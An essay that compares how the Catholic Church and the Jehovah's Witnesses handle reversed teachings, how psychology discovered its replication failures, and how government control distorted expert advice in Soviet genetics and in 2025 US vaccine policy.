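In 1864 Pius IX published the Syllabus of Errors, a list of 80 propositions that he condemned. They included the claims that everyone is free to adopt the religion that reason leads him to think true, and that it was no longer useful for Catholicism to be the only religion of the state. Earlier popes had gone much further, as Noonan describes in *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (1999). In 1184 Lucius III ordered Church courts to hand unrepentant heretics to the state for punishment, and in 1520 Leo X condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning heretics is against the will of the Spirit. As late as 1940 John A. Ryan, an American priest known for his liberal politics, defended the duty of an ideal Catholic state to suppress heresy.

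In 1948 the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued that governments have no such duty in principle. Other theologians attacked him, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject. The Second Vatican Council later brought him in as an adviser, and he helped to draft its declaration *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965). After a long fight, the bishops approved it by 2,308 votes to 70. In it they declared that every person has a right to religious freedom, and said they intended to "develop the doctrine of recent popes".

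Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, one of the leading opponents, said that if the new teaching was true, then what the Church had taught before was false. Murray supported the declaration, but he admitted in *Religious Freedom* that the Church had been late to accept the principle and that theologians had yet to explain how its teaching had developed from the Syllabus to the declaration.

The American cardinal Avery Dulles offered an explanation in *Development or Reversal?*, his First Things review of one of Noonan's books. He pointed out that Pius IX was fighting governments that seized Church schools and tried to choose its bishops. He added that the council had declared only a right to be free from coercion, not a right to be wrong about religion, and had kept the teaching that people have a moral duty towards the true one. This reasonably explains much of the Syllabus but not Leo X, and Dulles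 goes too far in claiming that the principle of not coercing consciences "remains constant". Medieval theologians opposed forcing Jews and pagans to convert but thought that the state should punish baptised Christians who abandoned the faith, whereas the right declared by the council covers both groups.

### The death penalty

The Roman Catechism of 1566, which a pope published as a teaching guide for parish priests, held that a ruler who justly executes a criminal is obeying the commandment against murder. The popes executed criminals in their own territories until 1870. In 1995 John Paul II taught that execution was acceptable only if society had no other way to protect itself, and that such cases had practically vanished.

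In August 2018 Pope Francis changed the catechism's teaching on the death penalty. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018) acknowledges that the Church long considered execution an appropriate response to some crimes, but calls it "inadmissible" because it attacks a person's dignity. The Congregation's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018) describes the new wording as an "authentic development of doctrine" that does not contradict earlier teaching.

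The Vatican's doctrinal office says that rejecting the death penalty does not contradict earlier Catholic teaching. Whether that is right depends on which of its reasons justifies the change. One reason is that modern prisons can hold dangerous people securely. If the change rests on that, there is no contradiction, just as a surgeon who once amputated infected legs and now prescribes antibiotics need not think the amputations were wrong. The other reason is that even a murderer keeps his dignity. But a murderer in 1566 had the same dignity, so by this reasoning the catechism of that year was wrong to count his execution as obedience to God. In 2024 the same office stated that the death penalty violates everyone's dignity "regardless of the circumstances", which makes it harder to explain the change by better prisons.

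| Matter | Firm teaching | Change | Years between | What the Church calls the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending at interest | 1139 | 1830 | 691 | Development |
| The Earth's motion | 1616 | 1822 | 206 | Correction of theologians' error |
| Religious liberty | 1864 | 1965 | 101 | Development |
| The death penalty | 1566 | 2018 | 452 | Development |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counted from the decree of 1184, the change on religious liberty took 781 years.

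### Development or reversal

John Henry Newman published the theory behind the word "development" in 1845, the year he left the Church of England to become a Catholic. He had to explain why the Catholic Church of his day looked so different from the Church of the apostles, who had no list of New Testament books and no worked-out doctrine of the Trinity. He argued that when many people hold an important idea, they discover what it implies only gradually, as they debate it and meet new questions. For example, the first Christians worshipped Jesus and also believed in one God, and Christians disputed for about three centuries before settling on an official account of how the two fit together.

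Newman gave seven tests for telling a true development of an idea from a corruption. A true development keeps the original's general character and its principles, can absorb new material, follows logically from what came before, is hinted at early on, protects earlier developments, and lasts. The test about earlier developments matters most here, because Newman wrote that a true development "illustrates, not obscures, corroborates, not corrects" the older body of thought. He also argued that if God gave a revelation that would develop, he would probably provide an infallible authority to judge the developments. The theological commission agrees that the magisterium has the final say, which means that the authority whose consistency is in question also judges whether it has been consistent.

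Newman's examples were mostly about belief and worship. In an essay for the magazine America, Noonan (1999) applied the idea to morals, where the changes look much more like corrections. The Church came to allow charging interest, to forbid owning slaves, and to condemn suppressing heresy by force, which it had once considered a duty. Noonan, a believing Catholic, thought that each change reflected a deeper understanding of the Gospel rather than simply the correction of a mistake. He warned that past changes do not show that any particular new one is right.

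Slavery is a good test of the defence because Newman wrote about it. In 1863 he declined to call it intrinsically evil because, if it were, St Paul would have had to order the slave-owner Philemon to free his slaves at once. In 1993 John Paul II included slavery in a list of intrinsically evil acts. Dulles replies that popes had condemned the slave trade for centuries and that John Paul II took the list from a council document. To keep the teaching continuous, Dulles also supposes that the pope meant less than he wrote and would probably have added qualifications if pressed.

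Defenders and critics largely agree on what a reversal would be. The theological manual *Christian Moral Principles*, which argues against dissent, grants that simply contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it, and denies that this happened with usury. The two sides differ over what to compare. Dulles compares principles, such as justice between lender and borrower, and finds them unchanged, while Noonan compares the rules people had to live by. But a vague enough principle will survive any change in the rules. Doctors who bled their patients and doctors who stopped were both trying to help the sick, and that shared aim is not evidence that bleeding worked. Believers went to the Church to learn whether they could keep their deposits or had to punish a heretic, and the Church reversed its guidance on such questions.

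### 1914, 1925 and 1975

The Jehovah's Witnesses began in the 1870s as an informal Bible study group, according to *Jehovah's Witnesses*, a short academic survey. The founder, Charles Taze Russell, counted 2,520 years from the destruction of Jerusalem, which he dated to 606 BC, and arrived at 1914. In 1889 he wrote that God's final battle would end in 1914 with the overthrow of the world's governments.

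War broke out in the summer of 1914, and his followers understandably took it as a sign. But God did not replace the governments, and some followers left. The movement later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914, and Witnesses still believe this. Surf Wiki's *Unfulfilled Watch Tower Society predictions* also lists predictions for 1878, 1881, 1918 and 1925, and reports that the movement later reinterpreted nearly all of the dates up to 1925, often by holding that the events had happened invisibly. With so many dates, it is not very surprising that a war began in one of those years. And an event that nobody could have seen cannot add to the movement's track record.

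Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, made a more specific prediction in 1920, when he wrote that people could "confidently expect" Abraham, Isaac, Jacob and other faithful men of old to come back to life on Earth in 1925. They did not return, and attendance at the movement's yearly memorial of Christ's death fell from about 90,000 in 1925 to about 17,000 in 1928, though Rutherford's other changes also drove people away. The Watchtower, the movement's own magazine, reported in 1984 that Rutherford had admitted to colleagues, "I made an ass of myself."

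The third date, 1975, came from a book the movement published in 1966. It included a table in which 6,000 years of human history ended that year, and suggested that it would be fitting for Christ's thousand-year reign to begin then. Richard Singelenberg studied the effect on Dutch Witnesses in *It separated the wheat from the chaff* (1989). In a passage quoted in Watchtower Documents' *Watchtower Reworks the 6000-year Formula*, he stresses that the movement never said outright that the world would end in 1975, but says its hints had a "startling impact" on how much members preached. Alan Feuerbacher, a critic, acknowledges in *1975 New Info* that the movement printed cautions as well as encouragement. But in 1974, the movement's newsletter for members praised those who had sold their homes to spend the short time left preaching.

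After the predicted year passed, baptisms fell by a third in 1976, according to Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector*, a hostile article that draws on a former member. The number of active Witnesses fell from about 2.25 million in 1976 to 2.18 million in 1978, then recovered and is now about 9 million. The failed date reduced recruitment for a few years, which readers of *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of a flying-saucer group, might not expect, but it did the movement little lasting harm.

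In 1976 *The Watchtower* told disappointed readers that their own understanding had rested on wrong premises. But in 1980 the magazine admitted that "considerable expectation was aroused" (quoted in JWfacts' *1975*, a critics' collection of quotations) and accepted that its own publications had contributed. The Witnesses generally explain changes in teaching by saying that God gives his people understanding gradually, like growing daylight. They say that they suggested mistaken dates out of eagerness and never claimed to be speaking by inspiration. The scholar George Chryssides thinks that most changes of date came from new readings of Bible chronology, not from failed predictions.

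The account is partly fair, because today's leaders say they are neither inspired nor infallible, and the wording about 1975 was hedged. It fits earlier publications less well. Watchtower Documents' *The WTS Says It Is a Prophet and Inspired* (2018), another critics' collection, quotes the magazine describing the movement as a collective "prophet". In 1973 the magazine said of 1914 that "only God by his holy spirit could have revealed this." A movement can't credit God with the date it still defends and blame human eagerness for the ones it abandoned, unless it can explain how to tell the two apart beforehand.

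### Who may propose a change

Pressure for change in the Catholic Church often came from people with little or no authority in it. Merchants and missionaries asked for exceptions to the usury rule. The push for religious liberty drew on the experience of European bishops who had lived under Nazi and Soviet rule and American bishops who had seen Catholicism flourish without state support. Noonan found that most of the people who spoke up for the victims of slavery, the persecution of heretics and the death penalty were outside the institutional Church. Quakers were among the first to oppose slavery, and the first effective critic of executions was Cesare Beccaria, an anticlerical eighteenth-century Italian.

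The Vatican's 1990 instruction says that theologians' private objections can lead to "real progress", but it recognises no right to dissent. It also explains that some past judgements mixed true claims with uncertain ones, and that only time allowed people to separate them. Murray's case suggests that somebody also had to keep arguing, which his superiors had stopped him from doing. A rule that silences theologians who are wrong will also silence some who are right. Galileo was punished much more severely than Murray, who remained a priest and lived to see the council adopt his view.

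Among the Witnesses, a small Governing Body decides what the movement teaches. In 1977 Carl Olof Jonsson, a Swedish Witness, sent it a long study arguing that Jerusalem fell in 587 BC, the date most historians accept, and not in 607, the starting point Witnesses then used to calculate 1914. The movement expelled him in 1982. Raymond Franz, a former member of the Governing Body, had also come to doubt the 1914 teaching. His congregation expelled him in 1981, officially for eating a meal with a man who had left. Expelled Witnesses usually lose contact with friends and with relatives outside their household. In 2024 the leaders began allowing members to briefly greet most expelled people who come to a meeting, but not those the leaders regard as apostates, who actively oppose the teachings.

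The members' agreement about 1914 is poor evidence that the date is right, because those who openly reject it are expelled. The scientists who corrected Christy and Spencer's satellite record did not need permission from either man, and none of them lost their families over it.

### Preserving a revelation

Believers have a serious reply to the complaint that churches change their teachings too slowly. Scientists should change their minds quickly when the evidence changes because they are trying to find out new things, but a church that holds a revelation is trying to keep it intact, so it should be slow to change. Noonan accepts a version of this argument, comparing doctrinal changes to mutations in a living thing, most of which are harmful.

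The reply is sound if most proposed changes would be for the worse. Suppose only 10 of every 100 proposals are improvements. An easily persuaded church that accepts 90 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad will adopt 9 good changes and 18 bad ones. A stricter church that accepts 50 per cent of the good and 1 per cent of the bad will adopt 5 good changes and about 1 bad one. The stricter church does better, but it leaves five mistakes uncorrected. It should therefore expect some of its present teaching to be wrong, and ask for less certainty about the parts it has not settled.

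The assumption that most changes are harmful depends on the original teaching being mostly right. Someone who already believes that God revealed the teaching has good reason to think it is, but an outsider does not. A church's slowness to change gives the outsider no evidence either way, because a church that started with a false revelation would preserve it just as carefully.

The reply suits questions about what the apostles taught, such as whether they regarded Jesus as divine, because later generations are unlikely to have better information than the earliest ones. Even for believers, it does not suit the motion of the Earth, which no apostle claimed to have learned from God. Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that if anyone truly proved that the Earth moves, theologians would have to reconsider the passages of Scripture that seem to deny it. A year later, the cardinals abandoned this caution and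 declared the Earth's motion false, though they could have left the question open.

The reply also justifies waiting, but it does not justify punishing people in the meantime. A church that was unsure whether heretics had a right to be left alone could have kept studying the question without handing them over to be burned. Waiting would have been easier to defend if mistakes had not harmed other people.

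The argument from preservation does little to help the Witnesses, because their dates were innovations. The expectation about 1975 developed within nine years of the 1966 book and collapsed within a year. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end, so a movement concerned above all with preserving his teaching would have had good reason not to print the table of dates.

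## How psychology found that many of its results did not replicate

Psychologists have rerun hundreds of studies from their own journals, and only about half gave the original result again. This matters for the claim that trust in academics and trust in religious authorities rest on equal grounds, because one of the main reasons to trust academics more is that they are supposed to have a better track record.

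Researchers replicate a study by testing the same question with new evidence. They usually follow the original procedure with new participants, though they may also use existing data that the first team did not have. Reproducing a result is a weaker check, which means repeating the original analysis on the original data.

### Why a published result can be wrong

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Even so, far more than 5 per cent of significant results can be false. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies are small and detect a real effect only half the time, so they find 50 of the true effects. They also get significant results for 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. Almost half of their 95 significant results are therefore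 false.

| | Significant result | No significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true hypotheses | 50 | 50 |
| 900 false hypotheses | 45 | 855 |

Of the 95 significant results, 45 (47 per cent) are false. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) calculates the odds that a significant result is true by multiplying the odds that the hypothesis was true beforehand by the chance of detecting a real effect, then dividing by the significance threshold. In this example, the odds are 1/9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or about 1.1 to 1. If the studies were large enough to detect 80 per cent of real effects, 36 per cent of the significant results would be false. If half the hypotheses had also been true, 6 per cent would be false. Surprising claims from small studies are therefore the least reliable.

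Flexible analysis increases the share of significant results that are false. A researcher who finds nothing may drop a few odd participants, look at men and women separately, or try another way of measuring the outcome. If this turned one in ten of the failures in the table into a significant result, it would add 5 true findings and about 86 false ones, and 70 per cent of all significant results would be false.

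Journals also prefer positive results, so readers seldom learn of the studies that found nothing. If 20 teams test the same false hypothesis, on average one will get a significant result, and that team is the most likely to publish. Published effects also tend to be too large, because a small study often reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used a model of this kind to argue that most claimed findings in many fields are false. In a reply, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that the argument is partly circular. They said the model allows for so much bias that no study can provide strong evidence, which largely guarantees the conclusion. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous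 universe?* reports that other critics thought the model's assumptions too pessimistic. The model shows how false findings could be common, but measuring how common they are required rerunning the studies.

### The replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) was the first large attempt to measure how often psychology's results replicate. A group of 270 researchers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008, using the original materials where they could get them and enough participants to detect the original effects. Although 97 per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36 per cent of the replications did, and the effects were on average half as large as in the originals. About half the findings in cognitive psychology, which covers topics such as memory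 and attention, replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some replications differed too much from the originals. In one original study, white students at Stanford watched a video of other Stanford students discussing university admissions, but the replicators showed the video to students in Amsterdam. To test this reasonable objection, researchers later reran ten of the studies with procedures that experts had reviewed and improved, and the results were hardly any better.

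The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme that began in 2019 with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and involved 865 researchers. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report replications of 164 papers from 2009 to 2018. They selected papers at random from 54 journals, though which ones they could replicate depended partly on cost and on finding willing researchers. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a significant result in the same direction as the original.

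| Field | Papers replicated | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| All | 164 | 49% |

In 40 per cent of cases the replication found no significant effect, and in 10 per cent it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The typical correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The differences between fields are small enough to be due to chance, so psychology does not seem less reliable than neighbouring fields. Its bad reputation is partly due to psychologists having checked their results early and in public.

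Low statistical power explains few of these failures, since most of the replications had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But the replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest came from pooling the new data with the original data, which favours the original finding. It can also be unclear what counts as the same test. If a 2009 study of American voters used Barack Obama as its example, a replicator today could use Obama again or the current president, and the two choices may give different results.

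Other SCORE teams checked papers without collecting new data, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. The team could test 143 papers, and reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74 per cent of them and exactly for 54 per cent. The approximate figure rose to 91 per cent when the original researchers had shared both data and code. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each analysed the same data in the way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74 per cent of the time, found nothing clear 24 per cent of the time, and reached the opposite conclusion 2 per cent of the time.

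Laboratory sciences have similar problems. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported that fewer than half of several dozen biomedical experiments replicated, whichever of its five criteria was used. Tyner and colleagues note that replications in early-stage cancer research had also gone badly.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

One of the most famous studies in psychology is about religious believers whose prediction failed. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. No saucer came, and early that morning Martin produced a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God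 had cancelled the flood.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that followers who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts after the prophecy failed. The psychologists explained that persuading others eased what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts or with one's own behaviour. They suggested that the same process might explain why the first Christians preached so eagerly after the crucifixion, and some New Testament scholars took up the idea.

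In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly argues that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. He is not the philosopher Thomas Kelly who examined the argument from common consent. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he is a political scientist by training who works outside any university. He relies mainly on Festinger's papers, including a box that an archive had only recently unsealed.

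The papers show that the group was recruiting long before the flood was due. Martin told the observers that her job until then was to gather recruits. Charles Laughead, her most active follower, sent an announcement to more than fifty people. The book says that apparently none of them published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* had printed it in September 1954. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, and they described this period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and they presented this as energetic recruiting.

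The researchers had also influenced the group far more than they admitted. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed members to admit it, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer invented a dream about a flood to impress the group. When a psychologist came to check on the welfare of Laughead's children, an observer revealed the study to her and told her to stop, and university officials who knew about it then told her to drop the inquiry.

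Festinger's own accounts conflict. In 1956 he and his colleagues wrote that only eight of 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later he wrote that a group of 25 to 30 people "believed completely in the validity of these messages."

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on to lead another spiritual movement, and the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. Other researchers also looked for the effect, starting in 1962 with a Pentecostal group, and generally failed to find it. One of them, Singelenberg, studied Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses after 1975.

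The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He accepts that the study had ethical problems but does not think they undermine the concept of cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory. They add that Festinger expected belief to strengthen only under five conditions and never said the effect would be permanent.

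The Harmon-Joneses also dispute a 2024 experiment in which 39 laboratories asked students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions did shift towards their essays, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a larger shift among students who feel they chose to write, and the laboratories did not find one. The Harmon-Joneses reasonably object that even the students who were supposed to have little choice felt they had some. They also complain that only one of the two studies in the original 1983 article found the predicted effect, but that is as much a reason to doubt the original as the replication.

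Kelly goes too far when he says that every major claim in the book is false, since he admits that members kept believing for several days and that he found no record of the Laugheads recanting. But his evidence about recruitment and the psychologists' interference is strong, and he has put copies of the documents online. The book is no longer good evidence of how believers react to a failed prophecy. The theory of cognitive dissonance has to rest on the later experiments, and anyone who used the book to explain early Christianity needs another argument.

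The psychologists did very well on one part of Clifford's test for witnesses, because they were in the room. If Kelly is right, they were not honest, though readers had little reason to suspect this. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, remarked that Festinger's team would then be a better example of his theory than Martin's group, because the team had promoted its prediction after it failed.

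### What the failures mean for deference

A critic of academic authority can make a strong case from this record. Experts had reviewed and approved the papers, and professors taught many of them as established fact. Anyone who believed a typical psychology paper of 2008 because experts had written and approved it would, more often than not, have been wrong or at least much too confident.

Correction was also slow. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that 97 per cent of the articles in four psychology journals that used significance tests reported positive results, which suggested that negative results were going unpublished. Other psychologists repeated the warning in the 1970s. The Open Science Collaboration published its test 56 years after Sterling's article, and 97 per cent of the original studies it retested had also reported positive results. Kelly's article appeared 69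 years after *When Prophecy Fails*, although anyone could have compared Festinger's two accounts in 1957.

A defender of academic authority can reply that academics did this checking themselves. *Science* and *Nature* published the embarrassing results, whereas churches have usually described their reversals as development of doctrine. Kelly had no university post, yet a specialist journal published his attack on one of the best-known books in psychology. Many journals now require authors to share their data, and many researchers register their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to change the analysis afterwards.

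This reply is right that an institution deserves more trust if it corrects its errors than if it hides them, but it does not justify confidence in every paper the institution publishes. Error correction is a good reason to believe findings that other researchers have tried hard to overturn, but a poor reason to believe new findings that nobody else has checked. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the real problem is overconfidence, because published claims are less certain than they look.

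The failures weaken the contrast between trust in academic experts and trust in religious authorities, since a layperson's grounds for believing a surprising new claim in social psychology may be little better than a coin toss. But they don't strengthen the case for trusting religious authorities. A patient who learns that her doctor is right less often than she thought has no new reason to believe her priest about purgatory. Psychologists could also measure how often their findings failed to replicate, and nobody can do the same for teachings about purgatory.

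### One paper, a textbook claim and a field

Laypeople can use these results if they do not treat "science" as a single source.

A single paper with a surprising result deserves little confidence until somebody replicates it. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that one successful replication can greatly increase that confidence. If a second team tests each of the 95 significant results in the first table, 50 of which are true, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about 45 true findings and 2 false ones will pass. A finding that passes is therefore about 95 per cent likely to be true. Five true findings will fail, so one failed replication does not prove the original wrong.

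Experts can often tell which papers to doubt. In SCORE, two groups of people correctly predicted whether findings would replicate 76 and 78 per cent of the time, on each group's best measure. Three automated systems did not predict the outcomes consistently. So a layperson who reads about a striking study has good reason to ask what other specialists think of it.

Textbook claims ought to be safer because they have had time to survive criticism, and some are. In 2014 a team tested 13 psychological effects, many of them classics, with 36 groups of participants, and 10 replicated consistently. One of those 10 is that people who see a high number before estimating a quantity tend to give a higher estimate. Other textbook claims rest on one vivid story. In Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. According to The Debrief, the experiment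 came up in the trial of a former guard at Abu Ghraib prison, and in 2019 Thibault Le Texier argued that Zimbardo had designed it to produce the result he wanted. It is useful to ask whether a textbook claim depends on many studies by different people or on one widely retold study.

A field as a whole can be more or less reliable than its individual papers. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Geneticists responded by using much larger samples and demanding results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests, and their findings have since replicated far better. Psychology's replication failures are no reason to doubt that people are warming the planet, since that conclusion depends on several kinds of evidence that many teams have checked,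 including teams that hoped to refute it.

### Relying on scientists without trusting them

Hardwig held that a layperson can rationally believe an expert because she has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. The replication projects raise the question of what we can reasonably trust scientists to have done. In *How to trust a scientist* (2022), the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder says he thinks scientists are not justified in trusting one another to be reliable informants, whose claims are mostly true, at least in the biomedical and social sciences. He proposes that they trust one another only to make claims backed by evidence gathered according to the accepted methods of their field. That kind of trust can be justified even if many of the claims turn out to be false.

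De Ridder's proposal makes the scientist look more like a jurist. Sistani can be trusted to have followed the methods of his school, whether or not God agrees with the ruling. But a layperson usually wants to know whether a scientist's claim is true, and before about 2011 the accepted methods in psychology allowed much of the flexible analysis that produced false findings. A psychologist could follow them faithfully and still publish a finding no more likely to be true than false. Unlike jurists, however, psychologists could rerun the studies, discover that their methods were bad, and change them.

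Other philosophers put more weight on character. According to *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, Hardwig argued that peer review and replication cannot be the only defence against fraud, and wanted scientists to study research ethics. Torsten Wilholt argues that researchers make many choices that no rule covers, so their colleagues have to trust them to agree on how bad different errors would be. Hugh Desmond, in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, similarly thinks rewarding replications will not be enough.

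Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists do not need to trust one another. He says that to trust a colleague's report is to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for it, while to rely on it is to assume only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. For example, the baseball player Tony Gwynn had the best season of any hitter since 1941, with a success rate of .394. His manager would have been foolish to assume that he would get a hit on any given attempt, but was right to put him in the team. Likewise, a lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again when she meets someone else.

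Machery admits that most scientists do trust their colleagues. He cites a senior researcher who stopped checking a younger colleague's data because the results were exciting, and later learned that the colleague had made them up. Machery advises her to keep working with others, but to rely on them because of real signs of competence and good intentions. He does not mind if people call this a weaker kind of trust, but he insists that "scientists do their best" is a much smaller claim than "scientists are doing well", which is what people hear when told to trust science.

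Machery's argument covers only scientists, but laypeople can adopt reliance too. It suits a reader who tries a study technique from a new psychology paper, because she loses little if it fails. It is less comfortable for a patient who must decide on an operation this week, because she often has only one chance and can't spread the risk as a manager does over nine hitters.

A churchgoer might say she relies on her bishop in the same way, without assuming he is always right. But relying on someone requires that they be able to succeed. Gwynn's hits showed that he could, whereas no bishop has a comparable record of being right about purgatory.

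## Government control of expert advice in Soviet genetics and US vaccine policy

The psychologists who reran their colleagues' studies could publish the failures without government permission, but scientists do not always have that freedom. After 1948 the Soviet government decided what biologists could teach about heredity, and in 2025 the US health secretary replaced every member of a committee that advised his department on vaccines. In both countries the institutions kept their names, but the way they reached conclusions changed.

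Laypeople may believe someone because of the post they hold or the body they speak for, or believe a conclusion because of how people reached it. Few people who follow a health agency's advice could describe how it reviews evidence, so in practice they treat its official status as a sign that it followed a good process. This is sensible as long as the two go together, but a government can change the process without changing the agency's official status.

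### Lysenko and the session of August 1948

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became famous around 1930 for vernalisation, which means moistening and chilling winter wheat seed so that farmers can sow it in spring. The treatment works, but his claims of large gains in yield relied on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. He also came to believe that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings, and he denied that genes exist. He later claimed that wheat could turn into rye.

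Lysenko's promises of quick harvests appealed to Stalin. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. His leading opponent was the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's largest seed collections. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

Some geneticists went on teaching. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Communist Party's science department, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side. From 31 July to 7 August the agricultural academy met to discuss the state of biology. Stalin had edited Lysenko's main report, but most of those present did not know this, and a few geneticists spoke against the report. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved it. Three of his opponents then publicly withdrew what they had said.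 The same day *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, printed a letter in which Zhdanov apologised to Stalin.

Within weeks the government ordered universities to dismiss geneticists, close their laboratories and rewrite their courses. About 3,000 biologists lost their posts, by a common estimate. Iosif Rapoport refused to recant, and the party expelled him. In 1949 police arrested Vladimir Efroimson, who had collected evidence of the harm Lysenko was doing to farming.

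A Soviet schoolteacher who followed the usual advice on choosing experts would have chosen Lysenko. He presided over one academy, belonged to another, directed the country's main genetics institute and had won several state prizes. Anderson puts the leaders of a field at the top of her scale of competence, and Lysenko led his field. After August 1948 professors, journalists and textbook writers all agreed with him, and biologists in Eastern Europe and China soon did too. Their agreement was no evidence that he was right, because dissenters risked their jobs.

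A careful reader could still have noticed something wrong, because the state published the record of the session, including the opponents' speeches and their retractions. The record showed that scientists had argued from experiments early in the week and then given way after a party announcement, without mentioning any new experiments.

### How genetics returned

Stalin died in 1953, and in 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, admired him and later had him reinstated. Physicists, whom the state needed too much to punish, protected geneticists. In 1958 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the atomic bomb project, opened a department at his own institute where they could work.

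In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against electing one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, and its members rejected him. Khrushchev fell from power that October. Within months Lysenko had lost his institute, and a commission that inspected his experimental farm rejected his claims about breeding dairy cattle. Soviet schools soon taught genetics again, more than a decade after biologists abroad had worked out the structure of DNA.

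The Soviet correction took about 17 years and depended on a change of government. A citizen who simply trusted official experts would have stopped believing in genes in 1948 and started again in the mid-1960s, without learning anything about heredity either time.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine advisers

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside specialists, has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. According to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), an IDSA Reporter article for infectious disease specialists, working groups first review the evidence. The committee then discusses benefits, harms and costs in public, votes, and sends its advice to the CDC's director. Insurers and federal programmes use the resulting recommendations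 to decide which vaccines to pay for.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. Kennedy had previously led an organisation that campaigns against vaccines. He argued that the committee had lost the public's trust, that its members had persistent conflicts of interest, and that it approved almost every vaccine it considered.

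Conflicts of interest are a legitimate reason for distrust, and Goldman lists them among the things a layperson should check. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of committee members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. The high approval rate also has an innocent explanation, since the committee mostly considers vaccines that regulators have already found safe and effective.

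In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) found that Kennedy replaced the members without the rigorous screening his department had used for decades. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups, calling the societies special interest groups. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. Parents would decide individually whether to vaccinate if the mother tests negative for the virus.

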